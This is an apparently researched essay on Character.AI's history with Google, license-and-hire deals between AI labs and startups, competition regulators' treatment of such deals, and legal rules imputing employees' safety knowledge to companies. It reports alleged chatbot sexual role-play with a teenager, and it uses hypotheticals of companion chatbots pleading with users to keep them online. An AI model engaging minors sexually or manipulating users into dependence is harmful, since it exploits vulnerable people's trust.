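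Thoppilan and colleagues had published a method for **filtering harmful replies**, and it was simple enough for a startup to copy. LaMDA wrote several candidate replies to each message, then estimated how likely each one was to be safe and discarded any that fell below a set threshold. It ranked the remaining replies by this score:

3 × P(sensible) + P(specific) + P(interesting)

Each P is the model's estimate of the probability that a human rater would give the reply that label. Safety is not part of the sum, so a reply's wit cannot offset a low safety score. But the operator chooses the threshold, and the researchers expected that different products might need different ones. Their own rules barred replies that promoted self-harm or were sexually suggestive.

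Character.AI had filters too, although it is not publicly clear how strict they were at first. Garcia alleges that chatbots engaged her son in sexual role-play. Fortune (2025) also reported her claim that the company did not give him adequate support or direct him to helplines. If she is right, Character.AI failed to prevent harms that LaMDA's rules explicitly covered.

Garcia alleges in her complaint that the app was rated suitable for children aged 12 and over until August 2024, and that the company "knowingly and intentionally designed" its software to appeal to minors and exploit them. Google's published warnings do little to prove that the company intended this, because they mostly discussed users in general. But they gave the founders a reason to be careful with young users, since an adult engineer had already shown how convincing LaMDA could be.

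Warnings about children came from people who could see how customers used the product. The Information reported that Character.AI employees worried about its effect on kids before the company's August 2024 deal with Google. In messages to staff that September, seen by The Information, interim chief executive Dominic Perella blamed slower user growth partly on the return to school. Management therefore understood by then, at the latest, that a good share of its users were students.

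In early 2024, Google also reportedly warned Character.AI that it might remove the app from the Google Play store over concerns about teenagers' safety (Insurance Journal, 2025). The claim came from The Information, which relied on one unnamed former Character.AI employee. The startup reportedly responded by strengthening its filters against sexually suggestive, violent and other unsafe content. Google declined to comment, and Character.AI did not answer questions about the report.

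This evidence is weak, and the date is too vague to show whether the warning came before or after Setzer's death on February 28. If the report is accurate, this was the second time the founders had heard a safety objection from Google. After the first, they were able to leave and launch elsewhere, but removal from the Play store would have cut off one of their startup's main routes to users.

### Did the founders lack the knowledge or override it?

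Some safety knowledge probably stayed at Google. In a sworn declaration in August 2025, Shazeer said that Character.AI's model drew on research he had published at Google but used none of its trade secrets, proprietary code or proprietary data. If so, the startup began without the 48,000 turns of conversation that Google had collected to train LaMDA's safety filter. It did not have Google's reviewers either. Shazeer said it had about 10 employees in the summer of 2022 and about 50 a year later.

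Garcia disputes that Character.AI was fully separate from Google. In her complaint, quoted in Insurance Journal's *Teen’s Suicide Turns Mother Against Google, AI Chatbot Startup* (2025), she alleges that Character.AI's underlying model "was invented and initially built at Google". Her lawyers pleaded this on information and belief, meaning they believed it but did not claim direct knowledge. A Google spokesman, José Castañeda, replied that the companies were "completely separate" and that Google had never had a role in designing or managing Character.AI's model.

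The central warning, that people may treat a humanlike chatbot as a person, was easy to remember without a transcript or test set, whichever side is right about the model. De Freitas had publicly named safety as a reason to hold Meena back. Shazeer says that his published research went into the new model, and the LaMDA paper describes the dangers alongside the methods. It is hard to believe that the founders took the methods with them without learning of the dangers.

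There is better evidence that the founders knew of the risks and put release first. In an April 2023 podcast, Shazeer described the startup's attitude as "let's just build this thing and launch as fast as we can". Garcia also quotes him as wanting to let people use the technology "however they want". Her *Complaint for Wrongful Death and Survivorship, Negligence, Filial Loss of Consortium* (2024) accused AI developers of launching products "without adequate safety features, and with knowledge of potential dangers". Her lawyers later argued that Shazeer founded the company to escape Google's safeguards.

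Shazeer denies this. He swore that he saw an opportunity to advance the field, and his lawyers wrote that he wanted to show what the technology could do through an entertainment app. They added that safety concerns and Google's policies "simply had nothing to do with" his decision to leave. That is hard to reconcile with reports that both founders told colleagues they were frustrated by Google's refusal to release the chatbot, since safety was one of the reasons Google gave. Still, someone can leave a company because it launches too slowly without wanting to build anything dangerous.

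A fast launch also doesn't prove that the founders ignored what they knew. They may have thought entertainment was a safer use than search, because few people would rely on a chatbot playing Socrates for facts. That view would be reasonable for factual errors, but it seems backward for emotional attachment, because role-play encourages users to respond to a character as if it were a person.

People who stay at a company can change their minds about the same risks. After OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, Google prepared to launch Bard, a chatbot based partly on technology Shazeer and De Freitas had worked on. In early 2023, Google said it wanted testers to have Bard even if it wasn't perfect. The known dangers remained, but competition had increased the pressure to launch. Character.AI's founders had felt that pressure earlier and had much less to lose than Google if a chatbot embarrassed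 them.

Dependence is a harder case because Google had named the risk without measuring it. The LaMDA team had published no failure rate, test or proven remedy for the founders to take with them. Acting on the warning would have meant paying for new research while trying to launch quickly, and even someone who took the risk seriously could easily have put that off.

Futurism's *On Deaf Ears* reports that Character.AI's founders returned to Google with 30 colleagues in August 2024 under a licensing deal. Until then, the only warning reported to have made Character.AI change its product was Google's threat to remove the app from its store.

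## Deals that license a startup's technology and hire its staff

Google rehired Noam Shazeer and Daniel De Freitas in August 2024 without buying Character.AI, which kept its app, its users and its separate legal existence. A license-and-hire deal consists of several agreements, which transfer knowledge or money but mostly leave the startup's liabilities with the startup.

### What each part of the deal moves

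The license transfers written knowledge. Reuters' *Character.AI signs licensing deal with Google, names interim CEO* reported that Google's license covered Character.AI's current language models and was non-exclusive, so the startup could license the same technology to others. The two companies have not published the terms, so outsiders don't know whether the license extends to test results or safety records. Even if it does, someone still has to give those files to Google's staff, who have to read them.

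A license also lets the new hires share what they learned at the startup. The fullest public account of such a deal is *Microsoft Corporation's hiring of certain former employees of Inflection* (2024), a decision by the CMA, the UK's competition regulator. Microsoft told the CMA that it licensed Inflection's technology so that the staff it hired could use their know-how without the risk of a lawsuit. The invented tester who could not share an old employer's failure rates could have done so if the new lab had held a license covering them. This may be the greatest benefit of these deals for safety knowledge, because a whole team can lawfully bring its findings, including those about what failed.

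Much of the license fee seems to pass through the startup to its investors. The $2.7 billion price of the Character.AI deal comes from press reports and Megan Garcia's complaint, not from a published contract. Investors received $88 a share, according to *Google Gets Character.AI Co-Founders*, an article in the newsletter The Batch. That was about two and a half times the share price in the last funding round.

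*Google faces antitrust investigation over deal for AI-fueled chatbots* (Sisco, 2025) reported that the buyout valued the startup at $2.5 billion. If the fee bought out every share at that price, only about $200 million would have been left for the company, but public reports don't give the actual split. The Wall Street Journal reported that Shazeer alone made hundreds of millions of dollars. The startup can't use money that went to shareholders to pay testers, or to pay damages if an injured user wins a lawsuit.

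The deal also ended an older financial tie. In 2023 Google had supplied the startup with cloud computing and received a convertible note, a loan that can turn into shares. Google gave up the note in 2024, according to allegations the judge assumed to be true in *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, 2025). Shareholders are rarely liable for what a company does, but having no shares made it easier for a Google spokesman to tell Bloomberg in 2025 that Google had "no ownership stake" and that Character.AI was still a separate company.

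Hiring a startup's staff transfers their tacit knowledge. Google hired the founders of Character Technologies and 30 members of its research team, out of roughly 130 employees, to work on the Gemini models. The founders' personal liability for earlier conduct stayed with them, because changing jobs doesn't cancel it. Kentucky's attorney general later sued the startup and both founders, but not Google, in *Commonwealth of Kentucky v. Character Technologies*.

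Microsoft paid Inflection and its shareholders for a release (a promise not to sue) covering any claims over its hiring of Inflection's staff, and made its job offers conditional on that release. The CMA redacted the price, but press reports put it at about $30 million, on top of about $620 million for the license. It is not public whether Google and Character.AI gave each other releases or indemnities (promises to cover someone else's losses, for example if a third party sues them).

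Neither kind of promise binds an injured user, who never signed it. An indemnity can change who pays, but a startup's indemnity is worth only what the startup can pay.

### The company that stayed behind

About 100 people still worked at Character.AI after the deal. Days after the announcement, they gathered at a staff retreat in Napa and questioned their new interim chief executive, Dominic Perella, whom they had known only as the company's general counsel. Bloomberg Law's *AI Founders Jump Ship for Big Tech, Leaving Colleagues Stranded* (2025) described the session as "no-holds-barred".

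The startup also stopped developing its own models and turned to open ones such as Meta's Llama 3.1, arguing that it no longer needed to build from scratch now that good models were available to everyone. This was probably sensible, since training a leading model costs far more than most startups can raise, but it made the startup's existing safety knowledge less useful. A red-team finding about the old model might not hold for Llama, so someone would have had to rerun the tests, and many of the people who best understood the old results now worked at Google.

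Most of the staff who deal with users seem to have stayed at Character.AI or joined around the time of the deal. In October 2024 the company announced that it had hired a head of trust and safety and a head of content policy within the previous six months. People in these roles write an app's rules and handle reports of harm. The deal therefore put much of the knowledge of how the models worked in a different company from most of the knowledge of how they affected customers.

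### Shazeer leaves Google again

In June 2026 Shazeer announced that he was joining OpenAI. He had been a vice president of engineering at Google and had led Gemini with Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals. Quartz, citing Reuters, wrote that the 2024 deal had required him to return to work at Google. Any terms about how long he had to stay are not public, but he left after less than two years. Under California law, Google couldn't have used a non-compete to keep him. A company can instead spread pay over several years, which makes leaving expensive but doesn't prevent it.

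Google still has the license, the models Shazeer helped train, and the colleagues who worked with him. It has lost his judgment and the experience of running enormous experiments that Axios says such researchers also bring. Singh and Agrawal's study of inventors suggests this loss could be large. Dean left two months later, so Google lost two of Gemini's three leaders in one summer.

A later deal suggests that Google paid the $2.7 billion mainly for Shazeer and his team. When Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, Disney agreed to pay $20 million for a non-exclusive, perpetual license to the startup's intellectual property, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes*. Google's reported price was 135 times as high. The comparison is unfair because the technology was two years older by then and a bankrupt seller can't bargain hard,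 but those differences alone probably don't explain such a large gap.

Google brought Shazeer's team back to improve its reasoning models, according to The Decoder's *Google's Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer joins OpenAI after two-year return stint*. It doesn't appear to have wanted him for what he knew about the risks of companion chatbots, even though very few people had seen those risks from inside both Google and Character.AI.

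During those two years, Shazeer could speak most freely at Google about what Character.AI had learned about dependent users. As an employee, he could discuss Google's own files, and the license probably covered at least some of what he had learned at Character.AI. OpenAI had no such license as of April 2025, when the defendants in Garcia's lawsuit told the judge that only Google held one. Shazeer presumably still owes confidentiality to both of his former companies, Google and Character.AI. If nobody at Google asked him about dependent users, Google missed a chance to learn from work it had paid to license.

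### How long acquired staff stay

The best numbers on how long staff stay come from ordinary acquisitions. J. Daniel Kim, a management researcher, used US Census data to follow workers at technology startups that larger companies bought. About 33 percent of them left the buyer within a year, compared with 12 percent of similar people the buyer had hired in the usual way. At that rate, about 21 of the 32 people who moved from Character.AI to Google would still be there after a year.

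Kim attributes departures after an acquisition to workers not having chosen their new employer. In a license-and-hire deal, each worker chooses whether to accept an individual offer, so fewer may leave. The offers can also be very generous, but these researchers have more rival companies trying to hire them than almost anyone in Kim's data did. Nobody has published a comparable count of departures for AI deals, and the evidence from individual leaders is mixed. Mustafa Suleyman, Inflection's co-founder, was still running Microsoft's AI work in late 2026, more than two and a half years after his move. David Luan, who led the startup Adept, left Amazon in early 2026 after about 20 months.

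Staff who stay with the startup may also leave or lose their jobs. Scale AI, which supplies training data to AI labs, cut about 200 employees, or 14 percent of its workforce, roughly a month after its chief executive left for Meta. Google hired the leaders of Windsurf, which made an AI coding tool, in July 2025. Another startup, Cognition, bought the rest of Windsurf within days, and three weeks later it laid off 30 people and offered buyouts to the remaining 200 or so. An employee in that group who had a safety warning to pass on could have had three sets of managers in a month.

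### Four other deals

The deals differ in how much of the startup moved. The prices below are reported figures, except for Meta's stake, which the companies announced.

| Deal | Price | Who moved | What remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Inflection, March 2024 | About $650 million | Almost all staff, including two founders | The chatbot Pi, the technology and a plan to serve businesses |
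| Amazon and Adept, June 2024 | About $330 million | About 66 percent of staff, including founders | A small company that kept its technology |
| Meta and Scale AI, June 2025 | $14.3 billion for 49 percent of the shares | The chief executive and a small group | Most of the staff and the data business |
| Google and Windsurf, July 2025 | About $2.4 billion | The chief executive, a co-founder and about 40 others | The product and most of the staff, soon sold to Cognition |

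Meta's deal differs from the others because Meta bought shares, although without voting rights. Deals that combine licensing and hiring have also spread beyond chatbots. PYMNTS reported that in December 2025 the chip maker Nvidia took a non-exclusive license from the startup Groq and hired its founder.

A safety commitment can stay with a company after the people who would carry it out leave, as happened at Inflection. In July 2023, Inflection and six other companies made voluntary safety commitments at the White House, including one to have both their own staff and outsiders test models before release. In May 2024, two months after nearly all its staff had gone to Microsoft, Inflection signed further commitments at an AI summit in Seoul. Signatories promised to publish a framework for managing severe risks by the next summit, in February 2025.

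Microsoft, which had also signed, published a framework. Inflection does not appear on METR's 2025 list of twelve companies with such frameworks. An innocent explanation is that Inflection had largely stopped competing to build the most powerful models. But its promise covered the work of a team that now worked for Microsoft, and Microsoft's framework reflects Microsoft's own decisions about risk. The deal gave Microsoft no evident duty to adopt any stricter limits that Inflection's staff might have planned for Pi.

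Summer Yue led Scale AI's Safety, Evaluations and Alignment Lab, which tests and ranks models from many companies, before moving to Meta to direct alignment work. Scale kept the lab's name and its public rankings, so outsiders could still use the tests. It also kept the White House commitments it had made in September 2023.

Adept, Windsurf and Character.AI had signed neither the White House nor the Seoul commitments, and neither Adept nor Windsurf had a well-known safety team whose members one could trace. Character.AI promised in October 2025 to set up and fund an independent nonprofit called the AI Safety Lab. A year later the company was in bankruptcy and looking for a buyer, who may have little reason to pay for the lab.

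### When regulators treat a team as a business

Competition authorities can review a merger only if one business acquires another. Microsoft argued that it hadn't acquired Inflection. It told the CMA that employees had individually resigned and accepted offers, that no offer depended on others accepting, and that some people had stayed or gone elsewhere. Inflection still owned Pi and all its technology. Microsoft also said it had never wanted to buy the whole company, because it had its own chatbot and no use for Pi's users or brand.

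British law defines an enterprise as "the activities, or part of the activities, of a business", whichever legal entity carries them on. The Supreme Court has distinguished an enterprise from "bare assets", which a company could have bought or hired separately on the open market. The CMA therefore asked whether Microsoft had gained more from taking on Inflection's people together than it would have from hiring the same number of engineers one at a time.

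The UK's Competition and Markets Authority (CMA) decided that Microsoft had acquired an enterprise when it hired Inflection's team and licensed its technology. The team arrived with "established projects, priorities, shared know-how and ways of working", and it continued Inflection's work on consumer AI inside Microsoft. Because AI products go out of date quickly, the CMA considered the people who keep improving them to be the core of the business. It concluded that the team and its know-how would have counted as an enterprise on their own, and that the license strengthened this conclusion.

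The CMA in effect recognized what Harry Collins calls collective tacit knowledge. It was interested in Inflection's ability to build chatbots, but by the same reasoning, a red team that moves together should keep much more of its shared sense of what is dangerous than if ten companies each hired a few of its members.

The CMA then cleared the deal. It counted Microsoft and OpenAI together because of Microsoft's influence over OpenAI. The two had 60 to 70 percent of British visits to chatbot websites, but Pi had added at most 5 percentage points. Pi differed from its rivals mainly in what the industry calls emotional intelligence, and the CMA found that rivals could copy its features if customers wanted them.

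Germany's competition authority, the Bundeskartellamt, had previously doubted that it could review direct hiring at all, according to the Kluwer Competition Law Blog (2025). But in *Taking over employees may be subject to merger control in Germany* (2024), it called the Inflection deal a de facto takeover because the deal combined the transfer of staff with terms for using Inflection's technology. The price was above the 400 million euros that can trigger a German review, but the authority dropped the case because Inflection's chatbot, Pi, had too few users in Germany.

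Clifford Chance (2024) explains that the European Commission also regarded the deal as a merger. The Commission had taken up the case at the request of seven member states. After the EU's highest court ruled in another case that the Commission could not accept such requests from countries that had no power to review a deal themselves, the Commission took no decision. The three authorities therefore agreed that hiring a startup's team and licensing its technology could amount to taking over a business, but none of them blocked the deal.

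### Inquiries in the United States

American law requires companies to report most large acquisitions before completing them. The threshold in 2026 is $133.9 million, according to Torys' *US antitrust regulators concerned with “acqui-hiring” in the tech sector* (2026), and the price of the Character.AI deal was far above it. But the requirement applies to purchases of shares or assets. Non-exclusive licenses and new hires generally don't count as assets, though an exclusive license can. This helps explain why so many of these licenses are non-exclusive, even when the startup has no other customer for one.

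Sisco reported in May 2025, citing unnamed people, that the Justice Department was examining whether Google had structured the Character.AI deal to avoid a formal review. The department had not accused Google of wrongdoing.

The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) has since taken a broader interest in these deals. Its chairman, Andrew Ferguson, announced in January 2026 that the agency was beginning to examine them, and in February several senators called them "de facto mergers" in a letter to the FTC and the Justice Department. In March, the two agencies issued a *Request for Public Comment Regarding Making Improvements to the Premerger Notification* (2026), in which they asked whether the reporting rules should cover such deals. The agencies were concerned that some deals leave a startup "intact but not competitively viable".

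WilmerHale's *FTC Eyeing Acquihire Transactions in Tech Industry* (2026) notes that the agencies can challenge a deal that nobody had to report, but they may learn of it too late. Ferguson told MLex (2026) in June that completed deals are hard to unwind but that his staff had become better at finding them early. A reporting duty would help regulators find deals early, but it would not by itself give them information about safety, because the reporting form exists to identify threats to competition. An official who learned that a startup's entire red team was leaving would have no obvious power to act unless the departure also weakened a competitor.

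### Why the liabilities stay with the startup

A regulator may therefore find that Microsoft took over part of Inflection's business, while anyone with a claim against Inflection still has to sue Inflection. Both can be true because merger control concerns a deal's future effect on competition, so the CMA could consider who would be building chatbots, whatever the deal's legal form. Injury law deals with who caused a harm, starting with the company that made or sold the product. Unless an exception under successor liability law applies, hiring a startup's staff doesn't make the new employer liable for harm the startup caused earlier.

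The facts that Microsoft stressed to the CMA would also help a buyer defend itself in an injury case. Inflection still owned Pi, ran it and decided its future. In August 2024, Inflection limited how many messages free users could send because it needed its computing power for business customers. If someone had sued over Pi that autumn, Microsoft could have cited that decision as proof that Inflection was in charge.

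In a conventional purchase, the buyer has a financial reason to investigate the startup's safety record before it signs. If the two companies merge, the combined company takes on the debts of both. If the buyer acquires the shares and keeps the startup as a subsidiary, the debts stay in the subsidiary, but a large judgment against the subsidiary reduces its value to the buyer. A company that only licenses the technology and hires the staff has less reason to ask about injured users, and may have a reason not to ask.

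This deal structure does not protect a buyer from claims about its own conduct. Garcia's lawsuit named Google for its alleged part in building and supporting Character.AI. Fortune (2026) reported in January that Google and Character.AI were settling with her and other families. A settlement is not a finding that Google did anything wrong.

### Do these deals shed responsibility?

Critics can point to the order of events at Character.AI. The founders and much of the research team left, shareholders received most or nearly most of a large payment, and the remaining company faced the families' lawsuits with fewer experts. Two years later it was bankrupt, and the people best able to explain its early design decisions were working on other products for other employers.

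That sequence doesn't prove that anyone designed the deal to escape liability. Garcia filed her lawsuit in October 2024, more than two months after the announcement, and no public document shows that the companies discussed claims by injured users during the negotiations. Better evidence supports the suspicion that companies use this structure to avoid merger review. The FTC's top antitrust official said in March 2026 that such deals appear designed solely for that purpose (Koenig, 2026, *FTC Antitrust Head Cites Acquihire 'Tension' With Deal Rule*).

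The deals also have advantages. They can close in days, while a contested merger review can last a year or more, and a startup running out of money may not survive that long. Investors get paid, which makes them more willing to fund the next startup. Users keep a product that might otherwise disappear suddenly, and injured people still have a company to sue. The Inflection case gives this defense some support, because the CMA thought the startup would have struggled to win customers from its rivals even without the deal.

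However, a surviving company can compensate an injured person only if it has money, and it can prevent further injuries only if it still has people who understand its product. Closing the deal quickly and paying investors don't help with either. The critics seem right that these deals separate knowledge from responsibility, whether or not the parties intend it. Ordinary resignations do this too, but a license-and-hire deal can remove most of a company's experts in a single day.

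Contract terms could fix part of the problem. Microsoft agreed to lend Inflection a team of the startup's former engineers for a transition period, so that their replacements could keep its systems running. A similar clause could require departing staff to list unresolved warnings, explain old red-team findings and answer the startup's safety questions for a year. A few researchers' time would have cost Google almost nothing compared with the $2.7 billion it reportedly paid in its own deal.

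Google's lawyers might still have advised against letting employees hired from a startup answer questions about its dangerous chatbot. An employee who did so for a year would learn about the danger while working for Google, and an injured user's lawyer could then argue that Google knew about it too.

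## When the law treats an employee's knowledge as the company's

To decide what a company knew, a court must first decide whose knowledge counts as the company's. Under the rule of imputation, American courts generally count what employees know about matters within their jobs, even if the employees never told a manager.

### The rule in the Restatement

The standard version of the rule is in the Restatement (Third) of Agency, a summary of American case law published in 2006 by the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and law professors. Courts often follow it, although it is not a statute. Its terms "principal" and "agent" here mean a company and a human employee.

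Under section 5.03, a company has notice of a fact that an employee "knows or has reason to know" if the fact is material to the employee's duties. But the company does not have notice if the employee was acting against it, as defined in section 5.04, or owes someone else a duty not to disclose the fact to the company. The rule governs only the company's legal position toward outsiders, such as customers it has injured.

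Deborah DeMott, who was then leading the drafting of the Restatement, illustrated the rule with an invented art sale in *When Is a Principal Charged with an Agent's Knowledge?* (2003). Isabella, a collector, hires Bernard to sell a painting. Bernard knows it is a forgery but tells the buyer it is a Vermeer, and he never tells Isabella the truth. Fraud normally requires knowing that a statement is false, but the buyer can sue Isabella for it because the law treats her as knowing what Bernard knew. Proving that he kept the forgery from her would not help her. If it did, people could profit from hiring agents who kept bad news from them.

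The law treats what an employee knows as the company's knowledge only if it matters to the employee's job. A lab is treated as knowing what the tester of its companion chatbot learns about replies that plead with users, but probably not what an accountant hears about them at lunch. If the tester moves to a second lab to work on a coding assistant, the finding is irrelevant to the new job, so the law does not treat the second lab as knowing it. If the second lab later moves the tester to a companion product, the finding becomes relevant, and the lab would have to rely on the confidentiality exception to avoid being treated as knowing it.

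"Reason to know" covers facts that an employee could reasonably infer. In another of DeMott's examples, an estate agent notices small piles of sawdust around a building, knows that they suggest termites, and looks no further. The owner then has reason to know about the termites. If the agent never inspects the building, there is no knowledge to impute, but an owner who had a duty to the buyer to have it inspected may still be liable. A red-teamer who sees a few pleading replies and stops looking likewise gives the lab reason to know of a problem. A lab that runs no tests avoids that knowledge but may be liable for not testing.

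The law does not normally treat a company's knowledge as the employee's. If someone sues a tester personally, the tester is not normally held to know everything in the lab's files.

### Employees who act against the company

Section 5.04 applies only when an employee acts "solely for the agent's own purposes or those of another person", so it does not cover mixed motives. In DeMott's example, Bernard hides a legal claim on a property because he will lose his commission if Isabella backs out of buying it. His knowledge still counts as hers because she chose to make his commission depend on the purchase. If the seller had bribed him to hide the claim, his knowledge would not count as hers.

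If a product manager buries a red-team finding to earn a bonus for launching on time, the law still treats the lab as knowing what the manager knows, because the lab created the bonus. The lab would have a better defense if a competitor had paid the manager to bury the finding. Even then, a court could impute the manager's knowledge to the lab if the lab knowingly kept a benefit from what the manager did, or if imputing it was necessary to protect an outsider who had dealt with the lab in good faith.

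The adverse interest exception comes up mostly in financial cases. After executives commit fraud, new management may sue the company's auditors for missing it, and the auditors reply that the company already knew. *Imputation, the Adverse Interest Exception, and the Curious Case of the Restatement* (Loewenstein, 2013) reports that auditors and other outside advisers have historically won, though the new Restatement may have changed that. The exception will rarely help a lab that ignored a safety warning, because employees who suppress warnings are usually trying to get the lab's product released.

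### Employees who owe someone else silence

The confidentiality exception dates back to at least 1925, when a Tennessee case, *Hurst Boillin Co. v. Jones*, excluded knowledge that "it is the agent's duty not to disclose". DeMott gives the examples of a lawyer who learns one client's secret while working for another, and a company doctor who treats an employee. The law does not treat the second client as knowing the first client's secret, or the employer as knowing what the employee told the doctor.

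An AI researcher's confidentiality agreement with a former lab can keep the law from treating the new lab as having notice of the former lab's unpublished failure rates, even if the researcher remembers them perfectly.

The law doesn't treat a company as knowing what an employee must keep confidential, but only if the employee owes that duty to someone outside the company. The law still treats a lab as knowing about a red-team report if the lab marks it "confidential" or tells testers not to send bad news to executives. DeMott points out that a company still has notice of a fact when an employee withholds it on the company's instructions.

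### What counts from an earlier job

English courts have traditionally considered where an employee learned a fact. In an 1884 case that DeMott describes, a company's secretary heard at the reading of a relative's will that someone had a claim on some of the company's shares. The court held that his knowledge did not count as the company's, because he had not been there on company business.

American courts mostly ask whether what an employee knows matters to their present job. DeMott thinks this is more realistic, since employers often choose people for what they learned earlier. A lab that hires a red-teamer for their experience with manipulative chatbots can hardly claim not to know what they learned from it.

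The employee does have to remember a fact for the law to treat the company as knowing it. *LC Bates Co. v. Austin, Nichols & Co* (Justice Wynne, 1956) concerned a Connecticut liquor wholesaler, Bates, that sold its business to a competitor in 1951. Bates's general manager, Joseph Heathy, went to work for the buyer. Bates had foreign liquor on order and later demanded a 5 percent handling charge for it. Its president testified that he had told Heathy before the sale that he expected the charge, but Heathy testified that he could not recall the conversation.

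The buyer won. Wynne explained that knowledge from before the job counts only if it was in the employee's mind while they worked for the new company, or was so recent that a court can presume it was. The trial court had not found that Heathy knew about the charge, so there was no knowledge to impute to the buyer.

This gives employees a reason to forget, or to claim that they have. DeMott would therefore rather courts presume that an employee remembers recent facts than make the injured person prove it. The presumption would help most when a researcher moves straight from one lab to another, and much less after several years. A tester who has forgotten the exact failure rate may still remember the pattern, and that could be enough to give the new lab reason to know about it.

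### Old GM, New GM and the ignition switch

The General Motors bankruptcy led to a detailed ruling on what happens when staff and files move together. General Motors ("Old GM") went bankrupt in 2009 and sold most of its business to a new company ("New GM"). The court approved this as a free-and-clear sale, in which the buyer takes the assets without most claims against the seller. Many of Old GM's employees and documents went to New GM. In 2014 New GM began recalling cars with a faulty ignition switch that could shut off the engine while someone was driving, and lawsuits followed.

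Robert Gerber, the bankruptcy judge, ruled in April 2015 that the sale protected New GM from most claims over Old GM's conduct. People could still bring the product liability claims New GM had agreed to take on, which covered accidents after the sale, and claims based solely on New GM's own conduct. Their lawyers therefore wanted to show what New GM had known from its first day. New GM objected that the lawyers were trying to attribute to it everything Old GM had known.

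Gerber (2015), in *In re Motors Liquidation Co*, settled that dispute in November. He held that a court could impute to New GM the knowledge its staff had, "whenever acquired". If an engineer learned about a defect at Old GM in 2005 and joined New GM in 2009, a court could treat New GM as knowing about it from the engineer's first day. New GM could be liable, for example, for refusing a repair that its staff knew was necessary, no matter when they had learned this.

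Gerber treated documents the same way. Where state law lets plaintiffs use a company's files to show what it knew, they could use a memo in New GM's files even if someone at Old GM had written it before the sale.

However, New GM did not acquire Old GM's knowledge merely by taking over its business. If the engineer had retired before the sale without telling anyone who moved to New GM, and had left no memo in the files New GM received, New GM would not have known about the defect. Gerber made an exception for the product liability claims that New GM had agreed to take on, where Old GM's knowledge could still count.

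Gerber was stricter about punitive damages, which punish a wrongdoer rather than compensate the victim. People injured after the sale argued that New GM had accepted Old GM's punitive damages because the sale agreement covered "all Liabilities" for certain accidents. Gerber replied that the rest of the clause limited that phrase to liabilities for death, injury and property damage, and punitive damages compensate for none of these. He also found it "entirely implausible" that a buyer would take on millions or even billions of dollars in punitive damages without mentioning them.

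Plaintiffs suing over cars that Old GM had made could therefore seek punitive damages from New GM based only on New GM's own knowledge and conduct. That knowledge included "inherited" information, meaning what its staff already knew when they arrived and what was in the files it received. Plaintiffs suing over cars that New GM had made could also use evidence about Old GM, because the sale had never limited those claims.

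Gerber did not find that any particular employee had known about the switch. He described himself as a gatekeeper who decided which claims the sale allowed, and he left it to other courts to apply state law on imputation. Those courts would eventually need to look at specific people or documents. Restructuring GlobalView, a law firm's blog, noted that both sides claimed victory. In 2016 an appeals court narrowed the protection the sale gave New GM because some car owners had not received proper notice of the sale, which is a separate issue from imputation.

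A license-and-hire deal resembles this sale because people and sometimes files move together. Gerber's reasoning about staff would fit such a deal, since he relied on what New GM's employees actually knew rather than on its purchase of the business. But New GM had bought Old GM's files, so its engineers had little reason to keep Old GM's secrets from it. A lab that hires a team without a license to the startup's information could invoke the confidentiality exception. A license that lets the team share its findings makes it easier to argue that the lab knows them.

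### After the employee leaves

Carroll (1931), in *New England Trust Co. v. Bright*, considered whether the law still treats an employee's knowledge as the company's after the employee leaves. Morrill, an officer at a Boston trust company, was secretly buying stocks for himself on the company's credit. Palfrey, who worked for the brokers handling the orders, knew about it. When that firm dissolved in March 1929, Palfrey joined a second brokerage, which continued to handle Morrill's orders. Palfrey left on August 1. Morrill kept trading, and in October he lost money and confessed.

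The second brokerage wanted the trust company to pay for the stocks, some of which Morrill had ordered after Palfrey left. The Massachusetts court refused to make the trust company pay. Palfrey still had the knowledge he brought from the old firm while he worked at the new one, so the court treated the new firm as knowing it too. After Palfrey left, Morrill kept trading in the same way and the firm's account books showed unusual changes, so the brokers should have investigated.

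The brokers had relied on *Blackburn v. Vigors*, an 1887 decision by the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court. *Of Notice To An Agent Part 2*, a chapter of an old legal treatise, describes what appears to be the same case. The plaintiffs' first broker had learned something about a ship but had not told them. The plaintiffs later bought £700 of insurance on it in good faith through different brokers, and the ship turned out to be lost. The House of Lords let them collect because the first broker's knowledge counted as theirs only in the business he had handled for them.

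The two decisions are compatible if the test is whether the same business continued. Carroll distinguished *Blackburn* on roughly this ground. A lab that keeps selling the same chatbot after its tester resigns is much like the second brokerage. If the lab starts a different product years later, after everyone who knew about the problem has left, it has a better argument that it no longer knows.

The tester's report may defeat that argument if it is still on file, because a court can treat the lab as knowing its contents even if nobody there remembers it exists.

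### Adding together what different employees know

Safety knowledge is often scattered among employees. At a hypothetical chatbot company, a tester knows that the chatbot pleads with users in long conversations. An analyst knows that thousands of teenagers talk to it for hours a day. A support worker has read complaints from parents whose children won't log off. Nobody has put these facts together, but a court must decide whether the company knows that its chatbot is keeping teenagers online by pleading with them.

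*United States v. Bank of New England, N.A.* (Bownes, 1987) is the leading authority for adding together what different employees know. Banks had to report cash transactions over $10,000. On 31 occasions, a customer, James McDonough, withdrew more than that from one teller by presenting several checks at once, each for less than $10,000. The bank did not file the reports on time, and a jury convicted it of 31 felonies.

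The trial judge had told the jury that the bank's knowledge was "the sum of the knowledge of all of the employees", so if one employee knew one part of the reporting requirement and two others knew the rest, the bank knew all of it. The appeals court approved this instruction. It reasoned that large companies divide work and information among their staff, so they should not escape liability just because no single person had all the information.

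The bank's conviction rested on more than combining what different employees knew. A former teller testified that the head teller knew the withdrawals were reportable and once chose not to file a report because McDonough was "a good customer". The bank had also instructed branch managers and head tellers, in an internal memo, to report multiple transactions totaling more than $10,000 in a day. The jury acquitted the head tellers of helping the bank break the law, but the appeals court still found ample evidence that the bank knew its duty.

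Critics have used this evidence to argue for a narrower rule. *The (Guilty) Brain of the Firm* describes a 1997 article by Thomas Hagemann and Joseph Grinstein, who called the broadest version of collective knowledge "a frightening bedtime story". They read the bank case as letting a court add employees' knowledge together only where there was willful blindness, meaning deliberate avoidance of the truth. Without such a limit, a company could commit a crime that requires knowledge just because one employee was out sick and didn't pass on a fact.

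*Getting Comfortable with Collective Knowledge* quotes similar objections from Martin Weinstein and Patricia Bennett Ball, who complained in 1994 that the decision lets prosecutors convict companies for negligent or reckless acts. This objection is serious when the law requires a guilty state of mind, because poor communication, though a fault, is different from knowing that one is breaking the law.

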